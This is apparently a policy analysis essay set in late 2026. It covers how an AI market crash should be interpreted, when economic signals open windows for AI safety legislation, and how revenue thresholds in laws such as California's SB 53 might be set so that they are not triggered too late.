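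Nvidia's history also suggests that crashes without a stall are common. Its shares fell by more than half in 2018 and by about 60 percent in 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT. AI kept improving from 2018 to 2025, so such crashes occurred in two of those eight years, or 25 percent. If the planner used that figure instead of 20 percent for a crash without a stall, the first answer would drop from 56 to 51 percent.

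Progress in AI can itself cause a crash. The policy writer Anton Leicht points out in *Bubble Politics* that investors have bet on futures that can't all happen. For example, if the labs' general models become good enough, companies that sell specialised products built on those models may lose their customers. Leicht also mentions the market's overreaction to R1, a model DeepSeek released in January 2025. R1 seemed cheap to train, which made investors doubt the need for so many chips, even though a cheaper way to train a good model is an advance in AI.

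### The signs of strain in late 2026

The first trouble was in the debt market. Phillips and Peck (2026) report in *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market* that yields on the bonds of CoreWeave, a heavily indebted company that rents out AI computing capacity, passed 15 percent on 14 October. CoreWeave's shares fell about 15.5 percent that day. Phillips and Peck found the immediate cause hard to identify, but high inflation figures had briefly pushed the yield on ten-year US government bonds above 5.3 percent that morning.

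*The cost of insuring against AI company defaults spikes* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that investors rushed to insure against default by CoreWeave and the cloud company Oracle. According to *Coreweave是否会引爆美国垃圾债市场？* (董), the price of insuring CoreWeave's debt implied a 63 percent chance that the company would default within five years. The rent CoreWeave pays also supports $14.1 billion of other companies' risky data center bonds.

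In late September, lenders were already charging very different rates for similar data centers. Bonds that depended on CoreWeave's rent paid about 4 percentage points more than safe bonds, compared with about 1.5 points when Amazon was the tenant. Lenders doubted CoreWeave more than AI. But Amazon could pay its rent from other businesses even if AI disappointed, so the low rate on the bonds that depend on its rent is not evidence that AI will succeed.

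CNA's *Why are AI stocks tumbling when demand is still booming?* (2026) describes how chip shares also fell in October, while demand for AI was booming and chipmakers' profits were at record levels. The next fall had a political cause. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the S&P 500 share index fell 4.4 percent after voters in the US midterm elections backed limits on data centers.

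By the end of the worst week, on 20 November, the technology-heavy Nasdaq index had fallen 10 percent. Nvidia had just reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, more than twice as much as a year earlier. In *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*, Croucher (2026) interprets the fall as a verdict on how companies finance AI. He cites a warning from the European Central Bank that a debt-funded boom could end in overbuilding and losses for lenders even if AI transforms the economy. Among the causes Bomey lists, fears that AI spending can't last have much to do with how good AI is, but tighter credit, the data center votes and a scandal around Nvidia's chief executive do not.

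Prices have moved both ways since then. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026) reports that stocks recovered on 1 December, although traders put the chance of another interest rate rise that month at nearly 90 percent. Three days later the Nasdaq lost 2.37 percent and Nvidia 7.81 percent, according to The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble* (2026). Investors had learned that OpenAI had missed its revenue target. Of these events, the missed target comes closest to being evidence about AI capability, but it may partly reflect customers moving to rivals.

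| Observation | Main subject of the evidence | Seen by early December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave's borrowing costs rise sharply | Debt and interest rates | Yes |
| Shares fall after votes against data centers | Politics and future computing capacity | Yes |
| Nvidia's shares fall while its sales double | Expected spending, and one company's scandal | Yes |
| OpenAI misses its revenue target | Demand for one lab's products | Yes |
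| Customers of all the leading labs use AI less despite lower prices | Usefulness of current models | No |
| Labs with plenty of cash cancel research computing | The labs' own expectations | No |
| Much larger training runs at several labs bring little improvement | Capability | No |

Planners can also look at capability directly. In the same week as the latest fall in share prices, the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest test network. Share prices add little information to such results, because most investors know less about the models than the people who test them do.

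### How much time a crash might buy

A crash caused entirely by interest rates could still delay dangerous AI, though Leicht expects the delay to be small. He thinks a crash would lower the labs' valuations and limit their access to computing power, but that companies have already committed most of the money for the next few years of construction. He thinks the computing power needed for AGI may already be on its way.

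A reader commenting on the newsletter of Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, argues the opposite. The reader says AI progress depends on exponential growth in computing power and on better algorithms, which require growing investment and more people joining the field. A crash would interrupt both, so it might slow AI much more than the dot-com crash slowed the internet.

Leicht is probably right about 2027. Bond investors were much less worried about data centers that were nearly finished. Two bonds relied on rent from CoreWeave. The one for a site due by the end of October 2026 paid 2.2 percentage points more than safe bonds, while the one for a site due in March 2028 paid 5.6 points more. A credit shortage would therefore mainly affect capacity planned for 2028 and later. Anthropic could also draw on its large cash reserves.

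A crash's effect after 2027 depends on how heavily AI progress relies on new chips. In the model from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, progress depends entirely on computing power, so if computing power grows half as fast, every milestone takes twice as long to reach.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) gives a much lower estimate of what lost computing power would cost. Its model covers the period after a lab has an Automated Coder, when AI does more and more of the research:

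pace of progress = research productivity × √(computing power used for research)

Research speed varies with the square root of research computing, so a lab that loses three-quarters of its research computing still works half as fast. Research productivity rises tenfold between the Automated Coder and AI that is better than the best human scientists in every field. If computing power doubles every six months, the step from one to the other takes about 18 months. The last column below uses the same equation to show how long it takes with slower growth, next to what the first model implies for a milestone that is also 18 months away.

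| Growth in computing power | If progress is proportional to it | If AI speeds up its own research |
|---|---|---|
| Continues | 18 months | 18 months |
| Halves | 36 months | 22 months |
| Stops | Far longer, as progress dwindles | 31 months |

A crash would cause a much longer delay if it came well before AI could do most AI research. Kokotajlo estimates that the Automated Coder is only 21 months away. If a crash now mainly reduced capacity from 2028 onwards, much of its effect might come when AI was already speeding up its own research, and the delay would be only months.

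Chips already installed would also keep working after a crash. If CoreWeave went bankrupt, its creditors would want to keep renting out its chips, probably at a lower price. A lab whose computing budget fell by 40 percent could still afford 20 percent more computing power if rents fell by half (0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2). Labs with long contracts would benefit less, because they would still owe the old prices. Cheaper chips would also help people who can't afford large amounts of computing today, including some who would misuse it.

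### Fewer labs, rescues and safety budgets

A crash would probably leave fewer and larger AI developers. Google can pay for AI research from its other businesses, whereas a lab that runs out of money may have to sell itself to a company like Google or Microsoft. With fewer competitors, labs would be under less pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments would have fewer companies to supervise. But the leading lab might also face weaker rivals, and Cotra fears that a lab in that position would keep its best models to itself.

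A crash could intensify competition between countries. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) argues that it could weaken the US lead and help China. If US officials agreed, they might give labs money and relax safety rules.

The US government might also rescue a failing lab or take it over. It has already shown an interest in individual AI companies. President Trump personally intervened at Nvidia in November, according to The Brussels Times. A government that owned a lab could see its strongest models long before the public did and require safety tests. It could also use the models militarily and keep them secret. Public revenue figures would then be even less useful as a warning.

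A larger crash would make a government rescue more likely. The economist Dean Baker (2026), in *The AI Bubble*, welcomes the recent falls because he thinks the bubble misdirects investment and does more damage the longer it lasts. He notes that pension funds and some insurers have invested heavily in AI companies. A later and larger crash would threaten more of them, so governments would find it harder to let a big lab fail.

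Labs that survive would have to cut costs, and safety research is an easy target because customers don't pay for it directly. The square-root rule in *Agreements Have a Clock* suggests that a lab would gain little speed by cutting it. Suppose a lab uses 65 units of computing for capability research and five for safety research. Moving all five to capability research would give that research 8 percent more computing but speed it up by less than 4 percent. A board short of money might make the cut anyway, particularly if it expected rivals to do the same.

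### Railways and the dot-com crash

Past crashes show that a technology can keep spreading after its investors lose their money. According to the mathematician and historian Andrew Odlyzko, investors in the British Railway Mania of the 1840s spent a share of the economy equivalent to $4 trillion to $5 trillion in the United States. The European Central Bank cites forecasts that the big US technology companies' cumulative capital spending will reach about $5.5 trillion by 2030.

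*Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko 2010) argues that reliable figures available at the time showed there would not be enough demand for all the new railways. The crash exposed bad forecasts of demand rather than a problem with trains. Companies never built about a third of the lines Parliament had approved, but the rest gave Britain a large network. *The railway mania of the 1860s* (Odlyzko 2022) finds that a later construction boom added about as much track as the first.

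The dot-com and telecommunications crash of the early 2000s followed a similar course. Telecom companies had laid far more cable than anyone needed, and many went bankrupt. Croucher notes that demand eventually caught up and people used the networks.

These cases are good evidence that a crash wouldn't end AI, but weaker evidence that it wouldn't delay it. Railway lines and cables can sit unused for decades and still be useful, but AI chips become outdated much faster. New chips become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year, so after three years a new chip does more than twice as much per dollar as one that has sat idle. The internet also spread over cables already in the ground, whereas labs have so far needed many more chips to train each much better generation of models.

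Almost 20 years also passed between the peaks of the two railway booms, and safety researchers would value a delay of even about five years. People also tend to remember the technologies that recovered. AI went through two long periods of reduced funding, known as AI winters, in the 1970s and from the late 1980s. Both followed technical disappointments, so both times the loss of funding was a sign that progress had slowed.

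### Money and credibility for safety work

A crash could hurt AI safety organisations more than the labs. Some of the safety organisations' donors own shares in AI companies, including Anthropic. Suppose a foundation has $1 billion, including $600 million in AI shares. If those shares fall by half and its other investments by a fifth, it has $620 million left. If it gives away 5 percent a year, its annual grants drop from $50 million to $31 million.

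Some donors deliberately hold AI shares because they expect the shares to rise if AI advances quickly, giving them more to donate when safety work is most urgent. If AI stalls, they will have less to give, but the need will also be smaller. This works as long as share prices follow capability. In a crash caused by interest rates, the donors lose money while the need stays the same. A foundation can reduce this problem by keeping two or three years of planned grants in cash or short-term government bonds. It might then be able to hire engineers and rent chips for less after a crash.

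The credibility of experts who warn about AI is harder to protect. Leicht observes that most experts on advanced AI earned their reputations by predicting faster progress than others expected. Politicians could treat a crash as proof that these experts were wrong, and warnings of catastrophe would suffer most because they depend on rapid progress. He advises people who have made such warnings to keep quiet for a while, because he thinks repeatedly explaining that share prices and technology are different things would be correct but would make matters worse.

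*How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, written by a sceptic of near-term AGI, raises the opposite worry. It warns that effective altruists, whose movement funds much AI safety work, may interpret a crash in a way that lets them claim they were right all along, or may keep moving their forecasts back a year, as Elon Musk has done with self-driving cars.

Planners can guard against this by writing down, before a crash, how likely they think a crash would be if AI stalled and if it did not, and which results would convince them that it had stalled. Leicht doubts that recording such views in public is worth the effort for most people. A private record would still make it harder for an organisation to fit its explanation to the conclusion it prefers.

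A crash can damage safety work enough to outweigh the reassurance it provides. In the example where rates or debt add a 40 percent chance of a crash, a crash lowers the estimated risk from 15.5 to 14.2 percent. But if weaker safety work raised the risk without a stall from 20 to 22 percent, the estimate would return to about 15.5 percent. If it raised that risk to 25 percent, the estimate would be 17.3 percent. A delay in AI progress would lower these figures if safety researchers still had the money to use the extra time.

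## When do economic signals open the way for AI safety policy?

A crash could make politicians less willing to listen to people who warn about AI, but other economic news could make them more willing. Legislators argue about employment figures every month, but few can judge what a capability test means. Economic data published too late to alert people to one dangerous model may therefore still help pass a law in time for later ones.

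### Kingdon's three streams

The political scientist John Kingdon tried to explain why governments can ignore a problem for years and then pass a law about it within weeks. His Multiple Streams Framework describes three processes that mostly run independently of one another:

- **Problems.** Officials start to see some condition as a problem they ought to solve, because a statistic changes or something goes badly wrong.
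- **Policies.** Specialists write proposals and improve them, often long before anyone in power is interested.
- **Politics.** Elections, lobbying and the public mood change what politicians are willing to support.

A policy window opens when the three come together. In *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, the blogger gabsherm adds that windows are brief and hard to predict, so groups that prepare in advance have the most influence.

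Economic statistics can draw attention to a problem and change the public mood, but the policy that follows depends on which proposals are ready and who supports them. A report of job losses, for example, could lead to retraining grants, a tax on AI or mandatory safety tests.

### What drew attention in 2026

The economic news most likely to interest politicians came in late November. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, describe a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a non-profit that former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded. The report finds that the US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. The researchers say the gap comes from companies not hiring, rather than from layoffs.

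The estimated shortfall of 1.5 million white-collar jobs depends heavily on the assumed trend. The US has about 31.9 million of these jobs, compared with 33.4 million if employment had followed its 2005 to 2019 trend. The gap would disappear if trend growth since 2019 were about 0.7 percentage points a year slower. The researchers also caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap.

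Two of the report's other figures don't rely on that trend. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. In industries that use a lot of AI, the entry-level share of job postings was 3 to 8 percent below its recent average, but it hardly changed across the broader economy. The comparison between industries is the best evidence that AI is involved, although those industries may also have hired unusually heavily during the pandemic.

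| 2026 | Event | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Summer | Incidents with AI agents, and accounts from whistleblowers | Safety |
| Summer | Eleven AI bills clear committee in the House | Congress |
| July | AI company employees ask for help to pace AI research | Safety |
| Mid-September | Senators Kennedy, Sanders and Hawley promote separate AI bills | Congress |
| 6 October to 20 November | Nvidia's shares lose almost half their value | Economic |
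| 26 October | Anthropic files its prospectus | Economic |
| November | Midterm elections | Political |
| 23 November | Axios covers the missing-jobs report | Economic |
| 30 November | OpenAI calls for limits on superintelligence | Safety |
| By 4 December | Three detailed frontier AI proposals are before Congress | Congress |

The autumn's economic news came too late to have caused the September bills, which Stanciuc (2026) described in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* three weeks before Nvidia's shares began to fall. Earlier economic news, such as the labs' revenue growth, could still have contributed.

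The December proposals followed every other event in the table, so their timing does little to show what caused them. But the missing-jobs report seems an unlikely cause, since Congress rarely drafts a detailed bill in two weeks. Politics also partly caused at least one of the economic events, the fall in AI shares after midterm voters backed limits on data centers.

What people wrote at the time is better evidence of their reasons than the order of events. The employees argue that AI companies may be close to automating AI research and that no company or country wants to slow down alone. Their statement, which Anthropic co-founder Clark reprints in full in *Import AI 467*, cites no economic data. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar case for a slowdown, and in November his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined a law to bring one about.

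Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), joined other advocacy groups in a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September. The groups asked for binding safety standards and independent audits because of the summer's incidents and whistleblowers' accounts. They didn't mention jobs or revenue.

The three proposals in Congress also deal mainly with safety. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

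| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside AI companies |
| Main restriction | No binding federal safety standards | Approval before release | Binding standards, including for models that labs use only internally |
| Limits on the pace of AI development | None described | None described | The regulator could require them |

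These provisions respond to the dangers in the two letters, not to missing jobs. But sponsors can have motives that don't appear in a bill, so establishing why they acted would require interviews with their staff.

### Does economic change reach public opinion?

Workers have become more worried. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reports a Gallup survey in which 27 percent feared that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven points in a year. But people can worry about an issue without giving it much weight when they vote. Political scientists call that weight salience, and most surveys suggest that AI has little of it:

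- In April, only 6 percent of senior congressional staff put AI or data centers among the three issues they expected to matter most to voters, according to Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026). Inflation got 93 percent.
- Just before the midterms, voters' priorities were led by the economy, healthcare and the Iran war, as Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, found.
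- The forecasting site Metaculus' *What percentage of Americans will consider AI or advancement of computers/technology* asks how many people will name AI or computer technology as the country's most important problem in January 2028. The forecast is 11.7 percent. A comment on the page puts all technology issues together at under 0.5 percent so far.

When the AI Futures Project compared the predictions in *AI 2027* with reality, its biggest error was expecting the public salience of AI to rise faster than it did. The survey it had chosen showed no progress, but the forecasters think AI is much more salient than it was a year ago and wonder whether they picked the wrong measure.

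AI's economic effects could change how people vote without raising the number who mention AI to pollsters. Someone who can't find work because of AI might say that the biggest problem is unemployment or the economy. A planner who wants to know whether job losses are affecting public opinion should therefore ask people who name the economy what they think is wrong with it.

Revenue seems to have had little direct effect on the public. The labs' sales grew several-fold over the year, but the results of the AI Futures Project's survey didn't change. Fear of losing a job did grow, but that was before the missing-jobs report came out, and people may have been reacting to news about AI rather than to changes at their own workplace.

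Legislators can write AI bills without much public pressure. The House committees approved their 11 bills within months of the staff survey, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Public attention may matter more at the later stage when party leaders choose which bills get a vote.

Pew Research Center (2026) found in July that 51 percent of US adults agreed with neither party on AI policy. This leaves room for a bipartisan law, but also means neither party can count on gaining votes from one.

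### Preparing before the window opens

gabsherm gives three examples of crises in which Congress used proposals that already existed. In 2008, the Treasury had written a three-page plan months before Congress approved its bank rescue. A commission published more than 80 recommendations on cybersecurity nine months before the SolarWinds hack became public, and a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents drew heavily on them. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, surveillance proposals that had been waiting for political support became the core of the PATRIOT Act within weeks.

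Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) recommends the same preparation internationally, with draft treaties and agreed red lines that governments could adopt quickly. It studied the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack and the COVID-19 pandemic, and found that responses worked best when they relied on existing institutions and technical expertise.

These examples show that preparation can work, but not how often, because nobody has counted the proposals that specialists prepared for a crisis and Congress then ignored. gabsherm also notes that all three American laws grew out of relationships inside the government, which outside advocates may not have. A prepared proposal may also serve the people who wrote it better than it addresses the crisis, as critics of the PATRIOT Act would say.

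A weak proposal can also close the policy window. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) wrote in October that the window felt wide open, but that a draft bill Anthropic was circulating could close it, because many members of Congress would consider the problem solved if they passed a weak law.

It is hard to tell at the time whether a policy window is open. *A superintelligence bill was just introduced* argued that Kingdon's three streams had met when Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar drafted a bill to ban superintelligence. On 10 September, Gold (2026) was also optimistic about a separate bill, in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*. Five days later, Stanciuc reported that senators didn't expect any of the bills to move.

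The political calendar is easier to predict. In *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, Leicht expected a brief window for AI policy right after the midterms, followed by chaos once the primaries began. Bills that Congress hasn't passed by early January expire, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them after Democrats take control. Advocates can use the weeks before then to find more Republican sponsors, since the SAFE AI Act has only one and the other two proposals have none.

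### Jobs or catastrophe

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Existential risk, the possibility that AI will destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future, came last in every demographic group. The paper argues that concern about everyday harms would create demand for broader regulation.

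The message test doesn't establish that last step, because it measured people's reactions, not what legislators did in response. Concern about jobs has so far led mostly to help for workers. RAISE US began with more than $500 million for new forms of education and training, according to CT Mirror's *CT among first states in group trying to preserve jobs* (2026). The Rockefeller Foundation's *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US* (2026) says two dozen major companies and philanthropies back it. Companies can easily support retraining, since it doesn't restrict how they use AI.

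The economist Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents, wants the government to use revenue from AI-driven productivity gains to create jobs in care, education and public services. This could help many people, but it wouldn't require anyone to test a model before using it. The federal government may not provide even that help. Former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo has "almost no confidence" that it will deal with AI's threat to jobs, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Says Federal Government Unlikely To Respond Effectively* (2026).

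Warning of catastrophe leads more directly to safety rules, and it may be more persuasive now than when the paper tested it in 2025. Gonzalez (2026), in *Around 11 million US workers may face AI displacement*, writes that voters around the world have turned against AI because of existential risk as well as jobs and energy use. But if years pass without a catastrophe, the people who warned of one may look foolish.

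Advocates could ask for measures that serve both labor policy and AI safety. For example, a law could require large companies to report which decisions they have handed over to AI and how many people still review them. Labor officials could use the reports to see where hiring is likely to fall, and safety researchers could use them to measure how much companies delegate to AI. But such a bill can draw opposition from people who object to either purpose.

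### During a boom or after a shock

During a boom, advocates can point to rapid growth as a reason to act, and they have time to correct a badly written bill. But the industry also has the most money to oppose them then. gabsherm counts more than 3,500 registered federal AI lobbyists. An argument based on growth also weakens as soon as growth slows. Someone who cited the labs' revenue growth to Congress in spring 2026 would have had to explain the slowdown by November, even though the newest models were much better at breaking into computer networks.

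Politicians are more willing to act after a shock, but they tend to respond to the shock itself. A wave of layoffs tends to prompt help for workers, and a market crash tends to prompt financial rules. A serious cyberattack by an AI system would most likely lead to safety tests. Advocates of safety rules should therefore prepare for incidents first, and use economic news mainly to show that AI is already too important to leave unregulated.

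### The cost of waiting for clear evidence

Some people think that if governments wait for evidence that everyone accepts, they will act too late. The delays in the current proposals support this view. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed. If Kokotajlo is right that the Automated Coder is 21 months away, Congress would have to pass the act within three months for those measures to apply in time. Congress took more than a year after the SolarWinds hack to pass the law on cyber incidents. At that speed, those measures wouldn't start until the middle of 2029.

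*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) bases its principles on history, modelling and simulations as well as observed effects, so policymakers who follow it could act before harm appears in statistics. The objection is that a strict law based on a mistaken forecast would delay useful products and make people less likely to believe the next warning.

Governments can limit that downside by setting up a regulatory system early and using its strongest powers only later. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could order an emergency halt almost as soon as the law passed, but would not have to until there was a reason. A law could also tie some duties to a developer's revenue. The executive branch can act even faster. The White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

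## How should an economic threshold be set so that it is not reached too late?

California, New York and Illinois already tie AI safety duties to a developer's revenue, each with a threshold of $500 million a year, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) from AEI, a Washington think tank. Legislators chose that figure to decide which companies can bear certain duties. A threshold meant to warn of danger has to be set at a different level, which depends on how fast revenue grows and how long the response takes.

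### Deciding who has to obey

California's SB 53 covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). These developers must publish basic facts about each new model and report serious safety incidents. A "large frontier developer", one whose combined gross revenue with its affiliates was above $500 million in the previous calendar year, must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models it uses internally.

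The legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but conceded that their models might pose catastrophic risks later and that another law might then be needed. Bargaining also influenced the exact figure. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists the increase from $100 million to $500 million among several changes that addressed opponents' concerns.

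SB 53 relies on capability tests to detect danger. Each large developer's plan must define thresholds for judging whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and revenue only determines who has to write a plan.

Out of Control's *More on SB 53* points out that the law counts all of a company's revenue, not just what it earns from AI. Google would therefore be a large developer even if it gave its models away, but a start-up that raised $2 billion from investors and trained a frontier model would not be one if it sold nothing.

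New York's original test would probably have covered the start-up. The original RAISE Act, as published by the New York State Senate, defined a large developer as one that had trained an expensive frontier model and spent over $100 million on computing. An amendment replaced this test with California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. A lab has to pay for training before it can sell the result, so computing spending is an earlier indicator than revenue.

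The federal FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, combined revenue with spending. According to PolicyRisk's summary, a large developer was one that had more than $50 million in revenue over the previous three years and had spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. For the top tier, whose members must hire a licensed outside verifier, the figures were $5 billion and $10 billion. The start-up would still escape because a company has to meet both thresholds, but it would be covered if meeting either one were enough.

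Basing the threshold on the previous calendar year's revenue also adds a long delay for a fast-growing lab. Anthropic's run rate grew about tenfold in 2024, to roughly $1 billion, so its revenue that year was probably between $390 million and $550 million, depending on how evenly it grew. If SB 53 had applied throughout 2025, Anthropic might have been exempt from the heavier duties until the end of the year. By then its run rate was $9 billion and it had released Claude Opus 4.5.

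### Sharing profits and replacing wages

Other proposed thresholds deal with the distribution of AI's gains. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, suggested that AI companies promise in advance to donate part of any extremely large profits. The share would rise with a company's profit relative to world output, which is now very roughly $100 trillion:

| Annual profit as a share of world output | Approximate amount today | Share of profit in this band to donate |
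|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $100 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $100 billion to $1 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1 trillion to $10 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $10 trillion | 50% |

A company with a profit of $2 trillion would owe $9 billion from the second band and $200 billion from the third, or about a tenth of its profit. The 1 percent band exists partly to test the arrangement before much money is at stake. A company keeps at least half of every additional dollar, so it never gains by earning less. Under SB 53, by contrast, one more dollar of revenue can trigger all the heavier duties at once.

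Profit would make a poor alarm, though. A lab that spends everything it earns on research has no profit, however capable its models are.

Anthropic (2026) has proposed economic policies for three levels of US unemployment: about 5 percent, about 10 percent, and above any historical peak. It chose unemployment because people understand the number and the government measures it regularly. At about 10 percent, it would support expanding unemployment insurance and adopting rules that slow the replacement of workers. Above any historical peak, it suggests studying new taxes and a universal basic income. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* proposes support that grows automatically when disruption "exceeds defined thresholds", but its summary gives no figures.

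Anthropic warns in its framework that the existing triggers for longer unemployment benefits "can fire late and unevenly". The company also wants the government to expand investment accounts for citizens while unemployment is still around 5 percent, because savings need years to grow.

### Working backwards from the danger

Suppose that danger arrives when annual revenue reaches *R*, and that revenue grows *g*-fold a year. Each figure comes out *L* years after the period it describes, and the response takes *T* years from then. If the newly published figure is *r*, revenue will have reached *r* × *g*^(*L*+*T*) by the time the response is ready. That has to be no more than *R*, so the highest safe threshold is

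*r* = *R* / *g*^(*L*+*T*)

With a reporting delay of three months (*L* = 0.25) and a response time of 18 months (*T* = 1.5), the threshold is *R* / 3^1.75, or about 15 percent of *R*, at threefold growth. At tenfold growth it is less than 2 percent. Eighteen months is realistic for a law that has already passed. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) reports that the governor signed the act on 6 July 2026 and that many of its duties begin in 2028.

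The next table keeps the reporting delay at three months and gives the threshold as a percentage of *R*. Two of the growth rates are from the labs' recent history: 7.5-fold in early 2026 and 2.4-fold since that summer.

| Response | Time needed | 2.4x growth | 3x growth | 7.5x growth | 10x growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move researchers to another project | 1 month | 75% | 69% | 51% | 46% |
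| Hire and train a new team | 6 months | 52% | 44% | 22% | 18% |
| Apply a law that has passed | 18 months | 22% | 15% | 3% | 1.8% |
| Pass a law and apply it | 3 years | 6% | 3% | 0.1% | 0.06% |

At all but the fastest growth rate, a foundation that can reassign its researchers within a month can wait until revenue reaches at least half of *R*. Advocates of a new law would have to start so early that the revenue figure would look unremarkable. At tenfold growth and an *R* of $1 trillion, their threshold would be about $560 million, close to the revenue threshold in SB 53.

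Waiting for a second quarterly figure before acting adds three months to the delay, so the threshold must be set lower still. With an 18-month response, it falls from 15 to 11 percent of *R* at threefold growth, and from 1.8 to 1 percent at tenfold growth.

Overestimating growth is usually safer than underestimating it. If a planner assumes threefold growth and revenue grows tenfold, the 18-month response is ready 11 months late. If the planner assumes tenfold growth and revenue grows threefold, it is ready 23 months early.

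For a quantity that rises by a fixed amount each year, the planner subtracts the rise expected during the lead time instead of dividing. If unemployment were rising by three points a year and new income support took a year to set up, the government would have to start when unemployment was at 7 percent for the money to arrive when it reached 10 percent.

### Not knowing the dangerous level

The formula needs a value for *R*, which nobody knows. Larsen's range for the leading lab's revenue at AGI, from $100 billion to $10 trillion, spans a factor of 100. Revenue takes 4.2 years to cross it at threefold growth and two years at tenfold growth. These are the thresholds for an 18-month response, compared with Anthropic's run rate:

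| Revenue at AGI | Threshold at 3x growth | Threshold at 10x growth |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $15 billion (passed in February 2026) | $1.8 billion (passed in spring 2025) |
| $1 trillion | $146 billion (not yet reached) | $18 billion (passed around March 2026) |
| $10 trillion | $1.5 trillion (not yet reached) | $178 billion (not yet reached) |

A planner might choose the middle value, $1 trillion, as a compromise. If AGI comes at $100 billion and revenue triples each year, the trigger fires about seven months after AGI arrives, including the three-month reporting delay, and the response is ready about two years late. Choosing the lowest value avoids this lateness, but if AGI comes at $10 trillion, the response is ready more than four years early. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the response costs.

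### False alarms and misses

Let *F* be the cost of responding when danger is not close, and *M* the harm from failing to respond when it is. If the probability that danger is close is *p*, responding is worthwhile when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*. The probability therefore has to be above *F* / (*F* + *M*). The costs below are invented, in arbitrary units:

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss | Respond if the probability is above |
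|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a bill and an emergency staffing plan | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| Move half of a foundation's grants to quick projects | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| Stop training larger models for a year | 400 | 600 | 40% |

A planner can use Larsen's range to convert a revenue figure into a rough probability of AGI. Anthropic's run rate of $81 billion would grow in 21 months to about $375 billion at 2.4-fold annual growth, or to $4.6 trillion at tenfold growth. If the probability of AGI is spread evenly across the range on a logarithmic scale, the chance that AGI arrives within those 21 months is 29 percent at the slower rate and 83 percent at the faster one. With the critics' lower limit of $1 trillion, the chances are zero and 66 percent. Giving the two lower limits equal weight produces chances of 14 percent and 74 percent.

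Both averages are high enough to justify the first two responses. The year-long halt is worthwhile only at the faster growth rate, so a few months of revenue data could reverse the decision. That is too little evidence to justify ordering or cancelling such an expensive measure, particularly since a lab could automate its research before its revenue reaches either limit.

### What a late number can still do

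Late information does little harm to some decisions. For example, a foundation could move some of its grants after a worrying capability test and the rest once revenue shows that customers find the new ability useful. Revenue would help the foundation distinguish a real advance from a high test score with no practical value. But a lack of revenue would not show that the ability is useless, because a lab may withhold a dangerous model from sale, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview.

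A revenue threshold can also keep safety measures from being dropped too soon. After two quiet years, a government might want to close its emergency AI team to save money. A rule could forbid this if the leading labs' combined revenue had more than doubled over the past year. If growth had already stopped but the revenue figures arrived late, the team would stay open for an unnecessary quarter, which is a small loss. Slow growth alone shouldn't permit the closure, since a price war or a withheld model can also slow revenue growth.

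The threshold for cheap, reversible steps can be very low because false alarms do little harm. For example, a foundation could pay lawyers to draft a bill, or a regulator could train inspectors, when AI revenue reaches 2 percent of the level they fear. If revenue then stalls, they can stop and lose only what they have spent.

### How companies could stay below the line

A lab has little reason to evade a foundation's private trigger, because passing it does not directly harm the lab. Legal thresholds create duties, so companies near one have an incentive to stay under it.

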